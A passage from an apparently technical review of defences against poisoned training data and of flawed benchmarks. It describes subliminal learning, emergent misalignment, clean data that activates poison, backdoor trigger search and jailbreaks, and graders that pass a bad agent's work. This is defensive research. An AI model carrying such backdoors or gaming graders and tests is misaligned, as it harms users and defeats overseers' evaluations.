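| Not rewritten | 75% | 69% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41% | 62% |
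| Safety instructions only | 40% | 60% |
| Safety instructions and harmless examples | 31% | 31% |

Plain paraphrasing weakened the backdoors considerably but did little against the poison without a trigger, probably because a paraphrased harmful answer is still harmful. The harmless examples made the largest difference against that poison, but the best method still left models that complied with almost a third of harmful requests. Before that attack, two of the four models had complied with less than 3%.

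In a timed test on one of the models, rewriting raised the total time for preparing the data, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting pretraining data would take far more work, because the rewriter would have to generate trillions of tokens, and generating a token usually takes more compute than processing one.

Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote LIMA, a clean fine-tuning dataset, and compared models trained on the two versions. With the best rewriting method, average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points for the others. This is reassuring about general ability. However, a small fine-tuning dataset mostly teaches a model how to respond, and the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning from pretraining, so they would not show whether the rewriter had dropped details such as dates, dosages or place names.

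Rewriting also makes different authors sound alike. In one example from Draganov and colleagues' tests of paraphrasing, the rewriter changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" in a list of things people forget to buy for a party. The meaning is the same, but the training data would lose an example of British English. Across a whole dataset, such changes would reduce the variety of dialects and personal styles, much as an outlier filter does.

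A curator could limit the loss by rewriting only the records a detector flags. A record flagged by mistake would then lose some of its detail instead of being removed. But any poison the detector missed would stay as the attacker wrote it, so the results for rewriting a whole dataset would no longer apply.

False claims are harder to handle, because a model that rewrites text faithfully will repeat them in new words, perhaps more clearly than the original. If the curator instructs the model to correct errors, it has to distinguish true claims from false ones, and any correct statement it changes by mistake becomes a new corrupted record. Keeping the original text with each rewrite would at least let someone find and undo those mistakes later.

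## Harmful datasets whose records look harmless

Deleting or rewriting bad records works only if a dataset contains identifiable bad records. Since 2025, researchers have built datasets that change a model's behaviour even though someone checking every record would find nothing wrong, or only mistakes that look harmless. The harm comes from a faint pattern across thousands of records, or from what the model generalises from them.

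### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the *student*, on text written by another, the *teacher*. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up the teacher's preferences from text that has nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment:

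1. Give the teacher a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, telling it to love cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats far more often than before. More serious traits, including harmful behaviour, can pass the same way, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can too.

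The original experiments worked only when teacher and student started from the same parameters. A small parameter change that makes a model's answers favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training a copy of the original model to imitate those numbers can therefore produce much the same change. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof by Cloud and colleagues that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher.

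Later work found that shared parameters help a great deal but are not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% exceeded every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on the same million lists from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and a Llama student in a few percent.

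The effect can also depend on the system prompt and the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. In the strongest case, a student named wolves in 98% of its answers with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using *LoRA*, a common method that trains a small add-on. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the parameters of a small model.

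### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

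An expert reviewer could still recognise insecure code or dangerous medical advice. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used errors that would hurt nobody, such as wrong answers to school maths problems. As the answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Datasets that changed a single fact about a recent event could also cause misalignment. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language-model judge checking for harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

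A judge that checked accuracy instead of harm might catch many of these false facts. The misalignment was worst, though, in models that still represented the old fact as true while stating the new one. If that conflict is the cause, a correct update that contradicts what the model learned earlier could have the same effect, and an accuracy check would not catch it.

Data carrying a hidden preference can pass data-level screens, so Draganov and colleagues recommend also examining a model's internals and auditing the model after training. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

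### Clean data that activates poison

Clean data usually dilutes poison or makes no difference to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where adding clean data made the poison take effect. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this effect.

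In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so a model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training attributes German to the task, which is the larger signal. The clean lists contain the task without German, so only the name is left to explain it. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that a student shows when it sees the name is

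L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on the same task. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples on the same task. Adding unrelated clean data leaves the figure at 3%. The formula does not explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works by itself.

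The pattern also appeared in a handwritten-digit classifier and in a test with harmful behaviour. In the harmful-behaviour test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming a task's criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. Models trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training data was clean, the rate was 15.7%. The language models in these experiments were small, nearly all the training used LoRA, and none of it was pretraining.

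A curator who tests each supplier's data separately could therefore approve a dataset that becomes harmful when combined with others. Testing the final mixture avoids this. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing source-identifying templates and tags before mixing, because these can act as triggers, but they have not tested the idea. Curators can keep the source information in a log outside the training text.

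### Comparing a dataset with a trusted one

If a curator has trusted data for the same task, a program can try to tell the two datasets apart. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tried this with number lists from a teacher model biased toward pandas and from a control. A random list from the biased teacher scored higher than a random control list 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That difference is too small to pick out individual records, but it could be enough to show that the datasets differ, because with 10,000 new records from each source, chance would typically move the figure by only about 0.4 percentage points.

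Small differences in frequency can matter. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. But data from two honest suppliers will also differ in style and subject, so a detectable difference is a weak sign of harm. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could easily separate two of their false-fact datasets by counting words, but could not tell from the wording which did more damage.

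SALVE, the method of Hu, Koyejo and Potts, instead looks for a system prompt that would make a model write the suspect data. If the teacher had such a prompt, then on average no other prompt predicts its answers better. The program therefore searches for the prompt s that minimises

average of −log p(y | x, s)

over the requests x and answers y in the dataset. It first finds a list of numbers that does the job of a prompt, then has the model put that list into words, one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the data.

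SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models that had been prompted to favor one of four animals. A search in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed prompts never identified the right animal. SALVE also identified the animal in data that had failed to change a student model but might still affect a different training run. It was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a direct change to its internal representations instead of a prompt.

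The best evidence on false alarms comes from real preference data, in which people or models have marked the better of two responses. The researchers selected subsets that made models flatter users or behave maliciously. For almost all of these models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. The prompts for randomly chosen subsets were almost always generic, which is encouraging, but those subsets all came from one collection.

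In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict a dataset's effect without training a model on it. They average a model's representations of the records, multiply the average by a number α, and add the result to the model's internal state while it answers test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

| Hidden preference in the data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
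|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| The United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The prediction for pandas took 449 seconds of computation, compared with 2,519 for training. Three of the four predictions had the right direction, but the one for Reagan was far too small. The method raised no false alarms on ordinary data, partly because the researchers counted changes below a threshold as zero. They also reported the result for the best α in a range, which a curator cannot choose without knowing the outcome.

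With several datasets from one teacher, a developer can look for what they have in common. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same model on each dataset and record how its parameters change. A hidden trait should change them in much the same way every time, while the effects of different tasks vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes. Suppose the average change is 10 in one direction, with a variance of 25, and 2 in another, with a variance of 0.1. If the two vary independently, the formula reduces the first to 0.4 and raises the second to 20. The developer then exaggerates the change in that direction and watches what the model starts to talk about. This recovered animal preferences that nobody had specified in advance, but the formula returns some direction even for a clean teacher, so a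 person has to judge whether it means anything.

### Persona vectors

A curator who knows which trait to worry about can look for it directly. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's representations that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can derive the vector from a plain description of the trait. It generates responses with and without the trait and subtracts one average representation from the other:

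v = mean of h over responses with the trait − mean of h over responses without it

Here h is the model's representation of a response. To score a suspect dataset D against a control dataset C, the program measures how far each record lies along v and compares the averages:

score = mean over D of (h · v)/‖v‖ − mean over C of (h · v)/‖v‖

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested eight such vectors on two kinds of false-fact dataset. They made the first by telling a model to assert a false fact and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training. Both kinds scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than true datasets that matched except for the disputed fact. The two kinds had similar scores, although training on the first caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The vectors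 therefore detected falsehood but did not predict how much misalignment it would cause. The comparison also required the matched true datasets, which a curator will rarely have.

Persona vectors can also monitor a model while it trains. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares a single vector for "evil" with a monitor that tracks seven traits.

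| Monitor | Misaligned cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| "Evil" vector, standard setting | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" vector, two alternative settings | 14.7% and 16.6% | 8.4% |
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |

If 10 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs went wrong, either monitor would catch nearly all 10 at these rates. The standard "evil" monitor would also stop about 250 good runs, while the seven-trait monitor would stop about 20.

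To find the responsible records, a developer can rank them by how closely their representations match the bad behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that ranking by gradients worked better for removing a small number of records, but ranking by representations did better as the number grew. It tested only one harmful behaviour in one family of models. When the advice is openly bad, a simple harmfulness rating may be enough. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that such a rating also identified examples that contributed heavily to emergent misalignment. The rating would presumably be less useful for wrong maths answers.

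### Features that respond to bad training data

A persona vector covers only a trait that somebody has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks a model's representations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used one with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

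The feature with the greatest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than a test on new models would be, because they chose the feature partly by studying some of those same misaligned models.

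The feature also reacted earlier than behavioural tests. It rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer has to train a model before checking the feature, but a small trial run could be enough. Even without examples of misaligned answers, the researchers could rank features by how much each one changed on the fine-tuning data. The top 100, few enough for a person to read, included the toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm.

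Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). A curator could hardly delete such material from pretraining data without also losing a lot of fiction.

### Auditing the trained model

An organisation without the training data can still test the finished model. Broad misalignment is fairly easy to find by asking questions, but a trait that depends on context is harder to find. In the test with gamed tasks, Clarke and colleagues measured 15.7% misaligned answers under the system prompt from training and 4.5% under an ordinary one, about the same as in the untrained model. A prompt that resembled the training prompt produced 9.5%. Auditors who can guess what the training data looked like should therefore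 include similar prompts in their tests.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test whether an auditor could recover the triggers. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The simplest method worked best. A program inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each one caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one, and instead found *jailbreaks*, which are strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them.

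Jailbreaks were also the main source of false alarms in the token search. In one backdoored Llama model, the median random token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens produced the attacker's label. In another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false triggers with a second test, which measures how strongly a small change in the prompt affects the parameters behind the model's normal behaviour. Real triggers tend to weaken this effect more than jailbreaks do, and the test kept nearly all of them. Even without the second test, finding that random tokens can jailbreak a model is a good reason not to release it.

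The search had two advantages that a real auditor would lack. Its list included the trigger, and the program put every token in the right position. It still needed about 3.6 million model responses for each combination. Trying every two-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would mean testing 10 billion candidates instead of 24,000. Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase, such as one that made models speak badly of a particular businessman whenever he came up. Others can also be triggered by related subjects. A model that had learned to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%, so an auditor could expose a backdoor by trying one example from each broad category, without finding the exact trigger.

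Ordinary benchmarks also gave a clue that a model was backdoored. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 percentage points between backdoored models and matching clean ones, while average scores over four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 points. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed the model's tone raised it. An auditor needs a matching clean model to measure this difference directly. A developer can often make one by fine-tuning the same starting model on trusted data, then compare the two models before release.

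## Finding wrong labels and leaked test questions

An auditor who tests a finished model also depends on data, namely the test's questions and answer key. Errors in the key usually lower a capable model's score, while questions that leaked into the training data raise it. Either fault can get a bad model approved. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it scores below 50% on a test of dangerous biology with short written answers. If 20% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that can answer 60% of the questions will score about 48% and pass. In a test of good behaviour, leaks are the greater danger. A medical chatbot that had memorised the safe answers would pass, but could still give dangerous advice to a patient who asked something new.

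Standard tests, or *benchmarks*, play a growing part in regulation, according to Fernandez-Llorca's *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies. Errors in a benchmark's answer key make rare failures easy to overlook. If 5% of the key is wrong, the developer of a model that scores 94% can blame the key for nearly every mistake. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove such errors, and found that leading models still failed some elementary maths problems.

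### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a way to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. It works with any classifier that gives a probability for each class:

1. Divide the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and have it predict the labels of the fifth. Repeat until every record has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. These *out-of-sample* predictions are necessary because a classifier may simply memorise the labels it trains on.
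2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold t_j is the average probability that the classifiers gave to class j on the records labelled j.
3. For each record, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely label. Leave the record out of the count if no class reaches its threshold.
4. Count the records in a table, with given labels in the rows and likely labels in the columns. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of records with that given label. The share of the total that lies off the diagonal is the estimated share of wrong labels, ρ.
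5. Rank the records by *margin*, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other. In a dataset of n records, flag the ρ·n records with the lowest margins.

Suppose a dataset has five pictures labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog".

| Given label | Probability of the given label for each picture | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.30 | 0.82 |
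| Dog | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.56 |

The last "cat" picture has a 0.70 probability of being a dog, which is above the threshold for dogs, so its likely label is "dog". The last two "dog" pictures have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 of being cats. Neither picture reaches the threshold for cats or for dogs, so the program doesn't count them.

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Not counted |
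|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Scaling the second row turns its 3 into 5. One label in ten is then off the diagonal, so the program flags one picture. The suspicious "cat" ranks first, with a margin of −0.40, compared with −0.10 and −0.20 for the two uncertain dogs. A simpler rule that flags every picture where the classifier gives the other label a higher probability would have flagged all three. The thresholds prevent this by accounting for the classifier's higher confidence on cats than on dogs.

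The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the individual record. This is reasonable for many accidental errors, since people mislabel leopards as jaguars much more often than as bathtubs.

Curators can clean training labels the same way. They remove the suspect records, give extra weight to the classes that lost the most records, and train a new model on the rest. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile", and found that cleaning the data before training moderately improved accuracy. The method should be much less effective against backdoors, because the classifier can learn the poisoned labels as a pattern. If stop signs with a yellow square carry the label "speed limit", the classifier will learn that link from four parts of the data and predict "speed limit" for the poisoned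 signs in the fifth, so their wrong labels would look correct.

### Label errors in ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to look for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. The table gives half of the results.

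| Dataset | Suspects checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated errors in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet, photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw, sketches | 2,500 (a sample) | 1,870 | 10.12% |

At least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, averaged over the ten datasets. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the labels the program had not flagged. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but the figure ranged from 15% for MNIST to 90% for a set of sound clips. False flags often came from unusual pictures with correct labels, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the suspected errors in CIFAR-10 did not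 match the errors people recognised.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong label, apparently because they had learned the systematic mistakes in the training data. On ImageNet, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6%. A company whose test data has a larger share of wrong labels than ImageNet could therefore choose the worse model and not find out until someone corrected the labels.

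### Errors in tests of knowledge and mathematics

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), reviewers labelled the errors in a subset of the questions by type, and traced questions to their original sources where they could. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, which would be about 900. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 of the questions. They found that 63 of 69 disputed questions had wrong answer keys, and that the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

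FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote specifically for it, had far more errors than its owner expected. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows that by June it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

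### Errors in tests of science

Removing questions that models answer correctly makes a test harder, but it can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions, discarded exact-answer questions that a model got right. Reviewers spent an estimated three to five minutes on each question and did not have to solve it if that would take longer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. Discarding the questions that models get right leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

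In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check all 2,500 questions and had models solve each one several times as a cross-check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams then independently repaired flawed questions, and 1,143 repaired questions passed a final review. The other 689 remained uncertain. The faults ranged from wrong answers to errors in notation. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong.

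The largest corrections came from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty and graduate researchers to sort apparent mistakes into three kinds: real model errors, faulty questions or reference answers, and correct answers that the grading program had rejected. The table shows the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score |
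|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics (part of Humanity's Last Exam) | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On three benchmarks built from public exercises, the experts blamed the model for only four of 152 apparent failures. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same value as √6·P/18. Grading also explains most of the score change on CritPt. The model already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions the experts audited when its answers to the original wording were graded against the experts' own solutions.

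Some of the corrected scores are probably too high, because on four of the six benchmarks the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. They would have removed faulty questions that lowered the model's score but kept any where its answer matched an incorrect answer key. That bias is too small to explain a rise from 13% to 95%, and anyone who relied on the original scores would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

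### Errors in tests of coding

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from a real software project and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Later, at least six engineers audited each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, about 82 problems. Many of the hidden tests required details that were missing from the task description. One required a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

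OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. Models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, and its engineers found that 249 tasks, about a third, were broken. The Decoder reports that the company has withdrawn its recommendation. The scores matter for more than marketing, because OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

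Most of these audits looked for good work that a grader had rejected, but *Veritas* (2026) looked for bad work that a grader accepts, which is the more direct way for a bad model to pass. An AI auditor read each grading program, wrote faulty solutions meant to pass, and ran them against the real grader. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 57 of 146 tasks had a weak grader. For 33 of them, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that nearly completed the task. For the other 24, even an agent that did nothing passed the comparison with the correct database. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line agents, six of 66 graders accepted corrupted output.

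### How far to trust AI reviewers

Statistics can suggest which questions to check before anyone reads them. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on a sound question too. When strong models fail a question and weak ones pass it, the answer key may be wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) calculated how closely results on each question correlated with results on every other question, and flagged the 50 questions with the lowest average correlations in each of nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

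The calculation took about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs results from many models; Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. The calculation also assumes that the whole test measures one ability, so a sound question about something unusual can look faulty.

They then had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It was given each question, the answer key and several models' answers. About 30 of the questions were invalid, and 98% of those that o1 called invalid were. This was an easy case because 93% of the faults were grading errors, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, 49 fewer than the company's engineers found.

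An AI reviewer can also agree too readily with a verdict it is shown. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of AI agents working in teams, had three language models judge whether each of 285 runs had succeeded. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, was 0.74 when they saw the grading program's verdict and 0.07 when they did not, so most of the apparent agreement came from copying the verdict. With the verdict hidden, one judge passed 53% of the runs, while the grading program passed 14%.

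*From Small to Large* (2026) audited 612 medical exam questions in a way that guarded against part of this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the questions without seeing any model's answers, and chose its own answer before judging the answer key. It flagged 136 questions, and 125 remained flagged after a second review. Removing those 125 raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. No clinician has checked the flags yet, so nobody knows how many are correct.

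Reviewers can demonstrate a fault in a coding task by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counted a suspected fault as confirmed only if the tests were run and either rejected an alternative fix or passed a bad one. Language models still judged whether the alternative fix was reasonable.

AI reviewers have been worse at repairing questions than at finding faults. In that audit, 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed every check. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) tested three models on rewriting questions from TruthfulQA. The share of questions with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

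Many audits also miss faults in questions that every model answers "correctly". *Jais 3* acknowledges this limitation in its own audit, which, to save effort, reviewed only questions that at least one strong model had failed. Such an audit would skip a question with a wrong answer key if every model had memorised that key from a leaked copy of the test.

### Searching for leaked questions

A developer who has the training data can search it for the test questions. A program breaks each question into overlapping runs of, for example, 13 words and looks for the same runs in the training text. An exact match is strong evidence of a leak and shows which pages to remove. But the search misses reworded questions. GSM8K contains the phrase "Jerica is twice Louis' age". A web page that said "Louis is half as old as Jerica" would reveal the same fact without repeating two words in a row, and a French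 translation would share only the names. Shorter runs catch more altered copies but also match common phrases. A near-duplicate search tolerates small edits but still misses a thorough paraphrase, which shares too little wording with the original.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they search the web for test questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that 45% of the MMLU questions it examined were online. This shows that the questions could have leaked into training data, but not that any particular model trained on them.

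Publishers can make the search easier by putting a *marker string*, a long random code, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then drop any page that contains the code. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that the code can also help detect a leak in a finished model. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, the code was almost certainly in its training data. The scheme depends on every developer applying the filter, and it fails when someone copies the questions to a forum without the code. A model might also learn the code from a page that discusses it but contains no questions. OpenAI advises developers to filter strictly for marker strings and publishers to protect their files with passwords as well.

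### Testing a model for memorised questions

Another check uses the order of the questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) lists Oren and colleagues' 2023 work among the methods for proving a leak. If the order of a test is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. An investigator calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in each of 99 random orders. Without a leak, the published order has only a 1% chance of ranking first.

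The check has a known false alarm rate and doesn't require the training data, but the investigator needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It is unlikely to detect a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if only a few leaked. It can also raise a false alarm if the order has a pattern, such as easy questions first.

The clearest evidence that test questions leaked into a model's training data is the model reproducing them from memory. If it is given the beginning of a question and completes it, it may have inferred the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) therefore gave four *base models*, which had only been through pretraining, a few solved examples and one question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Sometimes they wrote out other questions from the same test. The paper counted a question as leaked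 only if the model reproduced all of it along with its answer.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions and at least one spelling mistake from the original. It also recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek's comparable model recited 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. Even this strict rule produced some false alarms. All four models appeared to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, probably because its questions come in pairs of almost identical sentences.

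The paper then recalculated each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. But this correction is too harsh to measure ability. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so it answered about 86% of the unleaked questions correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. On HumanEval it solved all six of the problems it had not recited, though it may have memorised those too. The leak means that ERNIE's high scores aren't reliable evidence of its ability, but it doesn't prove that the model would fail on new questions.

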